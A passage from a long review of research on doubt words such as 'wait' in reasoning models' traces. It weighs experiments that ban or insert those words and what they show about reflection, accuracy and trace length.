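| AIME 2025 | 3.7 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9% |

This weakens the argument from easier problems. Qwen3-8B reflected most on MATH500, where reflection removed two-thirds of its errors, and much less on the AIME sets, where it removed hardly any. One explanation is that mistakes on easier problems are often slips that the model can catch by rechecking, whereas a wrong answer to a hard problem may come from a misunderstanding that the model repeats when it rechecks.

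Part of the gain may be an artefact of how answers were extracted, however. Answers in MATH500 and Olympiad Bench take many forms, unlike AIME answers, which are always whole numbers. If the extractor copied a first answer incompletely, the marking program could mark it wrong and then count a later answer as a correction made through reflection. People rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, so such mistakes could explain part of a gain of only a few points.

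Stopping the model at its first answer is a more direct test. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to do this. Qwen3-8B then used 29.9% fewer tokens on average, but its accuracy fell by 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%. That is about a quarter more errors, and on MATH500 the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model too soon, since accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 4.2 points even though the first and final answers there had differed in accuracy by only 0.4 points. Adding a second small model, which predicted from the question alone whether to allow more reflection, reduced the average accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token savings to 24.5%.

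Long and colleagues ran a similar test on checks made during the reasoning. Whenever a model began a recheck, they inserted a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking" and let it continue. Suppressing every recheck shortened the traces of three models by 11% to 13% and reduced their average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. They then suppressed a recheck only when at least about 80% of similar past ones had been unnecessary. Two of the models scored about half a point higher than with no intervention, and the third scored 0.9 points lower. Many rechecks are therefore unnecessary, but some prevent errors.

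The proofreader reply doesn't justify endless repetition. Magistral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral, averaged 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH500, which is hard to defend as proofreading. Even if the first one or two checks are worth making, most of that repetition could be habit.

A high rate of confirmation is also weak evidence of whether the model was unsure before it checked. Someone who goes back to see whether the front door is locked usually finds that it is, but may have been in real doubt. Lee and colleagues found that in mathematics and science problems, 78.1% of the steps a model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of those it doubted or rejected. A language model judged whether the steps were correct, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the broadest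 form of the habit view, that expressions of doubt only imitate human style.

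## What happens when a model is stopped from writing the words

Yu and colleagues take a middle view, that the re-checking is real but doesn't need the words of doubt. On this view, a model solving the pencil problem that could not write "Wait" might write "17 × 4 is 40 + 28, which is 68" and still answer 408. Banning the words is a way to compare the three views. If expressing doubt helps, as Kim and colleagues argue, accuracy should fall. If re-checking is mostly habit, traces should get shorter and accuracy should barely change. If only the words are dispensable, accuracy should stay about the same and the model should keep checking its work in different wording.

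Some models do well while almost never using "wait", the best-known marker of doubt. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that reinforcement learning had made much better at mathematics. The base models lacked "wait", and the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the trained models. But these models never learned to depend on it, so taking the word away from a model that uses it constantly is a harder test.

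### Setting a word's probability to zero

To suppress tokens, the software replaces the score of every banned token with minus infinity or a very large negative number before it turns the model's scores into probabilities for each draw. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a banned token has no chance of appearing. The probabilities of the remaining tokens rise in proportion to their original values.

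Suppose the pencil model has just written "398." and knows only five words:

| Next word | Score | No ban | "Wait" banned | "Wait" and "But" banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2.0 | 42.9% | 0% | 0% |
| So | 1.5 | 26.0% | 45.5% | 62.9% |
| But | 1.0 | 15.8% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Let | 0.5 | 9.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| The | 0.0 | 5.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% |

Suppose also that "Wait", "But" and "Let" all lead to a re-check, as in "But is 17 × 4 really 58?" or "Let me check", while "So" and "The" lead to the final answer. The chance of a re-check is then 68% with no ban, 44% with "Wait" banned, and 23% with both "Wait" and "But" banned. The amount of checking a ban removes therefore depends on which other ways of starting a check are also banned.

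When a word spans several tokens, Yu and colleagues block only the last token, and only when the model has just written the earlier ones. If "Alternatively" consists of three tokens, the model can still write the first two but must then continue with something other than the third. This can leave a broken word in the trace, which may disturb the reasoning for reasons unrelated to doubt.

### NoWait

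The best-known experiment of this kind is NoWait, which Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on the 2025 AIME and picked out frequent words. The final list has seventeen words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "but", "however", "check", "verify", "again", "now", "other" and "any". For each model, they then banned every token that contained one of these words, except for unreasonable matches they had removed by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". Without that step, the rule would also have banned "know", "many" and "against".

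They tested the ban on ten benchmarks. Four were text-only: three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Four used images and two used video. They ran each model five times with a limit of 32,768 tokens and counted unfinished traces as wrong.

The paper's headline figure, that traces became "up to 27%–51%" shorter, describes its better results. For the three main text models, traces on the mathematics competitions became between 13% and 31% shorter. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the ban. The first three models listed had gone through reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues class the other five as distilled, meaning they learned by imitating other models' traces.

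| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 |
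| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 |

Among the first three models, five scores rose and four fell, none by more than 2.3 points. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so even with five runs, chance can easily move a score by two or three points. The ban probably made little difference to these models on mathematics.

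The models could reason without the seventeen words, but they still needed to reason at length to maintain their accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the model it has already finished thinking. With this prompt, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 73.3% to 46.7% for QwQ-32B and from 81.3% to 25.3% for Qwen3-32B.

The ban did more harm outside mathematics. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 69.2% to 63.1%. On the four image benchmarks, QvQ-72B-Preview lost between 0.1 and 4.0 points, and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost between 1.8 and 7.3. Kimi-VL's biggest loss came on the benchmark where its traces shrank the most, by 60%.

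### Why distilled models lost more

The distilled models did about as well with the ban as without it on AMC 2023, the easiest of the competitions, but they all did worse on the two AIME sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to reason within a particular structure, which breaks when the keywords disappear, while a model trained with reinforcement learning reflects more often than it needs to and can do without some of that reflection.

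The data support this less strongly than they seem to. The largest losses are on the 2025 AIME, where the distilled Qwen3 models had oddly high starting scores. Without the ban, the 14B, 8B and 4B models all beat the 32B model from the same family. If those starting scores were lucky, the drops of 13 to 17 points overstate the ban's effect. On the 2024 AIME, where starting scores rise with model size as expected, the same three models lost about five points each.

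Model size is another possible explanation, because the Qwen3 comparison sets one 32B model against three smaller ones, and a larger model may be better at finding other ways to say the same thing. The training histories also overlap. Kou and colleagues list QwQ-32B and the Phi-4 reasoning models among those fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and the reinforcement learning came afterwards. The comparison is therefore between fine-tuning on traces alone and fine-tuning on traces followed by reinforcement learning.

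### The Kyoto experiments

Yu and colleagues, at Kyoto University, used a longer list of words and two much smaller models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They tested the models on BIG-Bench Hard (6,510 varied reasoning questions), MMLU-Pro (12,032 academic questions), the 2024 AIME and GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems).

The first suppression method was a prompt instructing the model to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed words. This was unreliable, and on MMLU-Pro it even made "wait" more frequent. The second method, token suppression, removed the listed words completely.

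They also ran two controls that many such experiments lack. In one, they banned unrelated words such as "near", "first", "value" and "result", and in the other, unrelated words chosen to be about as frequent as the markers. The table gives percentage accuracy on a single attempt.

| Model and test | No ban | Markers banned | Equally frequent words banned | Unrelated words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
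| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 27.5 | 25.7 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 61.5 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 88.8 |

Banning the markers raised accuracy in five rows and lowered it in three, but in every row it did less harm or more good than either control. The 1.5B model's accuracy on the AIME fell from 15.1% to 10.1%, but banning equally frequent words had the same effect, so the drop isn't evidence that the markers matter. These models depended on words such as "first" and "value" at least as much as on "wait" and "hmm". The same may be true of the models whose peak words Qian and colleagues banned.

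Yu and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Averaged over many problems, pass@k can distinguish between models that have the same ordinary accuracy. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that has a 50% chance on every problem. With 16 attempts, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores almost 100%.

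Token suppression often looked better when judged by pass@16. On GSM8K, the 7B model's pass@1 fell from 91.2% to 89.5%, but its pass@16 rose from 97.3% to 98.3%. On the AIME, its pass@16 rose from 48.1% to 58.8%, and the 1.5B model's rose from 35.3% to 36.3%. Yu and colleagues argue that if the markers were necessary, suppressing them should make correct solutions harder to find, no matter how many times the model tried.

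That is a fair argument that the words aren't strictly necessary. But someone who asks a question once gets the pass@1 result, and the AIME gain is about three problems. Pass@k can also reward guessing. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one about 81% of the time. A ban could therefore raise the score by making a model's answers more varied, without improving its reasoning.

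### A limit that favours short traces

Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which is a serious problem for their more favourable results. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same two models on the 2024 AIME with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, the 1.5B model scored 31.7% rather than 15.1%, and the 7B model 50.8% rather than 21.6%. Their traces averaged about 16,400 and 13,800 tokens, so the 4,096-token limit must have cut off a large share of the responses in Yu and colleagues' tests. Under such a limit, anything that shortens a trace can raise accuracy by letting the model finish, even if it makes the reasoning worse.

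The token limit may also have affected MMLU-Pro scores. With no ban, the 1.5B model scored 7.7%, below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. Many of its responses must have contained no usable answer, because they ran out of tokens or gave the answer in the wrong form. A small gain on that test, or the 7B model's rise from 38.7% to 41.5%, could come from more responses finishing within the limit.

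Of the four tests, the token limit is least likely to have distorted the results on GSM8K. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the two models averaged about 700 and 1,500 tokens on it, far below the limit. Banning the markers reduced GSM8K accuracy in both models, by 3.0 and 1.7 points. With 1,319 problems and five runs, these losses are unlikely to be due to chance.

Even so, the drops in accuracy can't be attributed to the loss of the words of doubt. The list of banned words includes "I", "we" and "let", and a model that can't write "Let x be the number of apples" has lost a standard way to set up a problem. Both controls also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, by more than banning the list did. The list also leaves out "but", "however", "actually" and "check", so the model could still start a check in several ordinary ways.

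### Checking that continues in other words

To test whether a model does start its checks in other ways, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort responses by whether they contained verification or revision during the reasoning, after an answer, both or neither. A statement of confidence or doubt alone did not count. Almost all of the 7B model's GSM8K responses that had contained reflection still did under token suppression. But the prompt asking for formal language moved many responses into the group with no reflection.

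Token suppression left the checking in place and lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 1.7 points. The prompt removed much of the checking and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, from 91.2% to 87.7%. The larger drop would be expected if the checks matter more than the words. However, the prompt changed the whole style of the response, so the extra loss may have other causes.

Language models are also imperfect judges of reflection. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from an early and a late stage of one model's training. By the experts' labels, the weighted share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one judge model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, although by a second judge model's labels it rose.

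Wang and colleagues give an example of a model still checking its work under the ban. Qwen3-32B was solving a pair of equations, $y^3 = x^2$ and $(y-x)^2 = 4y^2$, for positive numbers. Without the ban, it found the answer, 36, then kept interrupting itself to check again or try another way, and went through essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it discarded the impossible root as soon as it appeared, checked the solution once in both original equations and stopped. They conclude that the ban raises the threshold for reflection but does not eliminate reflection.

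Models also get around a ban, which makes it a weaker test. Kim and colleagues saw phrases such as "Hold on" replace the words they banned. In one of Wang and colleagues' sample traces, QvQ-72B-Preview was describing a video of a pendulum in English but switched to Chinese for "any" and "another" and to Spanish for "other". All three English words were banned. A count of English markers would have missed these substitutions.

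The same trace shows that checking can disappear under the ban. The question was whether the pendulum's energy changes when the experimenter adds something to the apparatus. In its original trace of 2,119 tokens, the model considered several possibilities, compared the five options and used conservation of energy to choose "keep same". With the ban, it described the video for 445 tokens and then gave the same answer without any argument. The reasoning about energy is gone, though Wang and colleagues present the result as more concise reasoning. The unchanged answer shows only that the model either didn't need that reasoning for this question or guessed well.

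### Banning the words only when the model is confident

A permanent ban treats every "Wait" alike. Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, made the ban depend on how certain the model already is of its answer. At each blank line in the trace, their software makes a side copy, adds the words "Final Answer" and lets the model complete it. This is a form of forced answering, and the main trace continues unaffected. The software then computes a certainty score

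$$C = 1 - \frac{\bar{H}}{\log |V|}$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions for the tokens of the trial answer and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Until the next blank line, it bans "Wait", "But", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and their variants at each token with probability

$$p = \max\left(0, \frac{C - 0.9}{0.1}\right)$$

If the model is completely certain, the ban is total. If $C$ is 0.9 or less, there is no ban.

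The threshold is less strict than it sounds. Suppose the model's trial answer is a single token, with a 60% chance of 398 and a 40% chance of 408. The entropy is 0.67 in natural logarithms, and the maximum for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is 11.9. That gives $C$ = 0.94, so the software would ban the doubt words 44% of the time even though the model is close to undecided.

Across seven models and four benchmarks, traces became 18.5% to 41.9% shorter, and each model's average accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. The most useful result is Huang and colleagues' comparison with bans applied regardless of the model's certainty, which they ran with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AMC 2023.

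| When the doubt words are banned | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87.5 | 5,861 |
| 25% of the time | 81.7 | 3,729 |
| 50% of the time | 80.0 | 3,266 |
| Always | 76.7 | 2,373 |
| Depending on certainty | 88.3 | 3,406 |

The ban that depended on certainty produced traces about as long as the 50% ban did, but accuracy was 8.3 points higher. So the difference comes from when the words were banned, not from how much shorter the traces became. The gap is only 10 correct attempts out of 120 (40 problems, three runs each), so the result needs repeating on a larger benchmark.

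The same table gives reason to doubt one of the NoWait results. Wang and colleagues found that a total ban lowered this model's accuracy on AMC 2023 by only one point. But they ran the model without its usual chat format, its accuracy before the ban was just 73.0%, and the ban shortened its traces by only 10%. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a total ban shortened the traces by 60% and lowered accuracy by 10.8 points, so the ban in the NoWait experiment may have seemed harmless because it changed the traces so little.

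If this pattern holds, doubt words have most of their effect before the model settles on an answer. That fits with *Oops, Wait*, which found that models use "wait" differently before and after the answer's probability jumps, and with Jiang and colleagues' finding that inserted warnings helped mainly during the first solution.

However, certainty is a poor guide when the model is confidently wrong. In the pencil trace, $C$ would be close to 1 just after 398, and the software would ban the "Wait" that leads to the correction. The method's good results suggest that such cases were fairly rare on these benchmarks, or that the models started the check in another way. In one of the exceptions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 71.4% to 64.0%, similar to its loss on the same test under NoWait.

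Kou and colleagues also tried a selective ban, which removed the marker after steps where the model's predictions had low entropy. The method failed to meet their preset criteria for success on four models. Confidence in the latest step may be a worse guide to when to remove the marker than confidence in the final answer, but the failure is a reason not to assume that every measure of confidence will work.

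*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes a method that lets the model write "Wait" or "Alternatively" and treats the word as a cue to test whether the reasoning so far is enough. The paper argues that suppressing every such word, as NoWait does, can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy.

### Banning the words that lead to empty checks

Liu and colleagues instead targeted reflections that merely affirm what the model has already written. They had a language model label whether each reflection in 500 traces affirmed earlier content, and its labels matched human labels about 81% of the time. On average, the first word of an affirming reflection had a lower probability than the first word of other reflections.

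Their method sets the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it is below a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the five-word example, "Wait" has a probability of 0.429, so a threshold of 0.3 would allow it and one of 0.5 would ban it.

With the threshold at 0.7, traces from five models were 5.7% to 15.5% shorter on average across four mathematics benchmarks, and average accuracy changed by −1.8 to +0.7 points. The paper's headline reductions of 8.4% to 18.7% come from using different thresholds for different models. At 0.9, which removes nearly every "wait", average accuracy fell in all five models, by at most 1.1 points.

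This method removes "wait" when the model is hesitant, while Huang and colleagues remove it when the model is confident, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. A low probability for "wait" means that the model could as easily have continued the solution, so the check was optional. When Liu and colleagues resampled the text at such points, some continuations re-checked and others stated the result. Where the model gave "wait" a high probability, the alternatives were mostly phrases such as "Let me double-check". Banning "wait" there would change the wording but leave the check in place, which helps explain why even high thresholds did so little damage.

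A model sometimes needs a check even when the check affirms its answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model counts the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf so that each subject stays together. It doubts its method, returns to it, gets 6 × 6 × 120 = 4,320 and writes "Yes, that's correct." The correct answer is 1,440, because there are two ways to order the subjects, six ways to order the mathematics books and 120 ways to order the English books. The check missed the mistake, but the word "Wait" made no difference here, since most of the resampled continuations without it also gave 4,320.

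## What happens when "wait" is added

Bans like the one Wang and colleagues tested keep a model from writing doubt words. The opposite experiment adds "Wait" where a model would have stopped. Suppose the pencil model reaches 398 without expressing doubt and is about to end its trace. If the software adds "Wait" there, the model has to continue from that word and is likely to calculate 17 × 4 again.

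If accuracy rises when "wait" is added, there are at least three possible reasons. The word itself may cause the model to check its work, any further text may help by allowing more computation, or the interruption may just prompt the model to change its answer, whether or not the answer was wrong.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of the experiment in *s1*. They fine-tuned an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They then used a method they call budget forcing to control how long the resulting model, s1-32B, reasoned.

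A reasoning model ends its trace by writing a special marker, then gives its answer. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker and "Final Answer:" early, which is a form of forced answering. To lengthen a trace, the software replaces the model's marker with "Wait" and lets the model continue. The software can do this several times.

In one example, s1-32B counted the r's in "raspberry" letter by letter and got two. After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and answered three.

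With budget forcing, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, blocking the marker twice per trace. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| When the model is about to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Block the marker, add nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
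| Block the marker, add "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Block the marker, add "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Block the marker, add "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 percentage points. "Wait" beat the other words by one problem, and the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% amounts to two problems. The 56.7% is also the best score across several settings, and picking the best score favours lucky results. Elsewhere in the paper, two models trained on different data differ by one AIME problem, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from −13.3 to +20.0 percentage points.

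"Wait" did no better than "Hmm" on the larger benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, each of the three words raised the score by four questions. On MATH500, "Wait" and "Hmm" left the overall score unchanged. The paper's main results show budget forcing raising the MATH500 score slightly, from 92.6% to 93.0%, but the score was already 93.0% before "Wait" was added. The gain came from the other half of the method, which cuts off a trace stuck in a loop and makes the model guess.

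The second row is more informative than the comparison between words. When the software blocked the marker and added nothing, the model still had to keep writing, but it solved 14 fewer problems on MATH500 and five fewer on GPQA-Diamond. Writing more was therefore not enough to help. However, all three words that Muennighoff and colleagues tried suggest doubt or a different approach. They did not try a neutral word such as "So" or "Next", which might have worked just as well.

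### Adding "wait" again and again

The gains from repeating "Wait" levelled off by the sixth time, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into a loop. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the effect of each "Wait" in s1-32B's published AIME outputs. For most problems, the answer never changed. Of two other problems, the model solved only one after the first "Wait" and only the other after the second. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Someone who didn't already know the right answer couldn't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

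Wu then added "Wait" twice to the outputs of four other models, running each on the 2024 AIME three times.

| Model | Accuracy at first (%) | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

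The strongest model, which had learned from R1's traces, almost never changed its answer. In more than half of cases, it responded to the second "Wait" with exactly the same text as to the first. This resembles the confirmatory reflection that Kang and colleagues found in unprompted traces. The two ordinary Qwen models changed their answers more often and gained slightly in accuracy, but the larger gain, 3.3 points, amounts to three more correct attempts out of 90. Wu added "Wait" after the model had finished its response and sent the whole conversation back, whereas *s1* inserts it into the trace before the model gives its final response, so the two procedures may have different effects.

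Wu also examines the graph that made budget forcing well known, which shows s1-32B's accuracy climbing steadily as it thinks for longer. Only the three rightmost points on the AIME curve come from adding "Wait". The others come from cutting traces short. As the limit gets tighter, more problems need a longer solution than the model has room for, so accuracy falls, which looks like a benefit of longer thinking when the graph is read from left to right. Wu produced similar curves by cutting off ordinary models that had never been trained on reasoning traces. The graph is therefore mostly evidence that interrupting a solution does harm, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a model continues past the point where it would have stopped.

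In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a post for the ICLR 2026 blog track, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul looked at other model families, models without reasoning training and other keywords, and reported both successes and failures. Metel, Cui and colleagues note in *Thinking Long, but Short* that making a model think longer can raise accuracy at first and then lower it as the trace grows.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) found worse results with models distilled from R1. The researchers restarted each finished trace up to 20 times with a short cue such as "Wait", within a fixed token limit. This almost always scored below ordinary sampling on two AIME sets, GPQA-Diamond and a programming benchmark. They suggest that the cue makes a model that already checks its own work second-guess itself and abandon useful partial results. However, they were proposing a rival method, and they allowed up to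 20 restarts, compared with two to six in *s1*.

### When a model changes course unprompted

A model may respond differently to an added "Wait" than to one it wrote itself. In more than a million traces, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied spontaneous changes of course and, separately, the effect of asking the model to change course.

They used DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method to train two Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every 50 training steps, each model attempted every test problem eight times at each of four levels of randomness. All three models worked on MATH-500. The smallest also worked on cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car.

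A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included a cue such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its plan. The guidelines for the people who checked GPT-4o's labels excluded small arithmetic fixes, so the pencil trace contains no shift by that standard. The study therefore measures changes in approach, which occur in about 6% of traces and are much rarer than doubt markers.

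Across the smallest model's three tasks, 2.6% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without. This comparison makes shifts look far worse than they were, because the model shifted often on Rush Hour puzzles and solved almost none of them, with or without a shift. Based on the paper's rates, Rush Hour accounted for about 83% of all traces with a shift and 41% of those without. Excluding Rush Hour, about 15% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 28% of those without. That makes traces without a shift about twice as likely to be correct, rather than six times.

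Even within one task, harder problems may prompt more shifts. The last column of the table gives the difference in accuracy associated with a shift, estimated by a regression that compares traces of the same problem.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Same-problem difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 | −8.3 |
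| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 | +3.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 1.5 | 28.2 | 66.1 | −8.3 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 5.0 | 28.2 | 45.7 | −5.3 |

Comparing only similar cases shrinks the mathematics gap by more than half for every model, and from 37.9 points to 8.3 for the 7B model. The crossword difference is positive but could easily be due to chance.

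The remaining 5 to 8 points may come from first attempts that were already going badly, so they still don't prove harm. Results from other models fit this explanation. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* that correct solutions are often shorter than incorrect ones to the same question. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled s1-32B repeatedly until its trace fit under a length limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. In a case they looked at closely, the short trace went straight to the right method, while the longer one backtracked a lot, apparently because it had started badly.

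d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also searched for "aha moments" in a strict sense. Earlier versions of the model had to have almost always failed the problem and rarely changed course on it, and at the current stage, traces with a shift had to be more accurate than average. In mathematics, the smallest model met these conditions in fewer than 0.6% of combinations of problem and training stage, and the shifts did not become more helpful as training went on. Nor did they reliably follow uncertainty, measured as the average entropy of the model's predictions. Shifts were more common in high-entropy crossword traces but less common in high-entropy mathematics traces.

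These findings may not apply well to models that reason at length. The mathematics prompt set a hard limit of 750 tokens, which leaves little room to recover after abandoning an approach. The researchers also tested R1 with matching prompts and again found lower accuracy in mathematics traces with a shift. But R1 solved only just over half of the MATH-500 problems in their tests, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues list its score as 97.3%, so something kept it from performing as it normally does. The shifts were also not entirely spontaneous, since the crossword prompt included an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed.

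### Asking for a second look

In the other half of the study, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recorded a model's first answer, then queried it again under the same settings with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They added the cue every time, so a bad start could not be what caused the shift.

On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Dividing these counts by the numbers of wrong and right first answers, respectively, gives $d$ and $f$ from the proofreader formula.

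| Model and task | First pass (%) | Second pass (%) | Wrong answers corrected, $d$ (%) | Right answers spoiled, $f$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, crosswords | 9.7 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 55.1 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 44.2 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 37.1 |

In mathematics, the smallest model was almost as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. With the same two rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would lose almost 14 points of accuracy. Only the 7B model was clearly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, and the Llama model's accuracy fell after the second pass. The cue therefore does not reliably help, even on a single benchmark.

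It is also unclear what produced the gains. No second pass without the cue is reported, nor is it specified whether the first solution stays in view during the second pass. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because a fresh attempt with an unchanged prompt would on average score 32.2% again, correcting as many answers as it spoiled.

Any improvement could come from the doubt in the cue or from the instruction to think "step by step", which researchers were using to improve models' answers years before the first reasoning models. If the model could see its first solution, it also had earlier work to build on and a second allowance of tokens. A fair control would replace the cue with a neutral request, such as "Please give your solution again", and keep everything else the same.

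In a follow-up, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three other cues with the smallest model. One began "Hold on, this reasoning might be wrong", another began with "Actually", and the third was close to the original. For each cue, the odds of a right answer afterward were 2.2 to 2.5 times higher for each additional standard deviation of entropy in the first response, after adjusting for the problem and for whether the first answer was right. The exact wording seems to matter less than whether the model was uncertain. But all three cues suggest that something is wrong, so the follow-up can't separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of asking again.

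### Reflection compared with a plain retry

A study of a very different task does include a plain retry. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight leading models of the time to produce new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. A valid question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, be clear and fairly simple, and not copy an existing test. In half of the sessions the models invented the questions, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions not already in such a test.

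Three language models graded the results, and a question failed if any of them objected to it. The models that wrote the questions then had to explain each failure and write advice for themselves, in the form of an explanation, keywords or instructions. They tried again with each kind of advice, and once more with only a request to replace the failed questions.

The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It could not have fallen, because the models retried only the questions that had failed. When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as the first attempt in 484 of 567 cases (85.4%). Weatherhead and colleagues report 85.3% for invented questions alone, counted by original question. So even after writing an account of its mistake, a model that failed again usually made the same kind of mistake.

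Part of this repetition may reflect how common one kind of failure was, so the plain retry is the better comparison. Without advice, 88.8% of the 143 failed retries repeated the original type of failure. With the three kinds of advice, which had 128, 146 and 150 failed retries, the figure was between 83.6% and 84.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from retrying questions the graders had rejected, with written reflection adding little.

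The result may not hold in mathematics, where a model can often test an answer by substituting it back into the problem. The graders agreed only moderately with human judgements (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### The word, the extra text or the invitation

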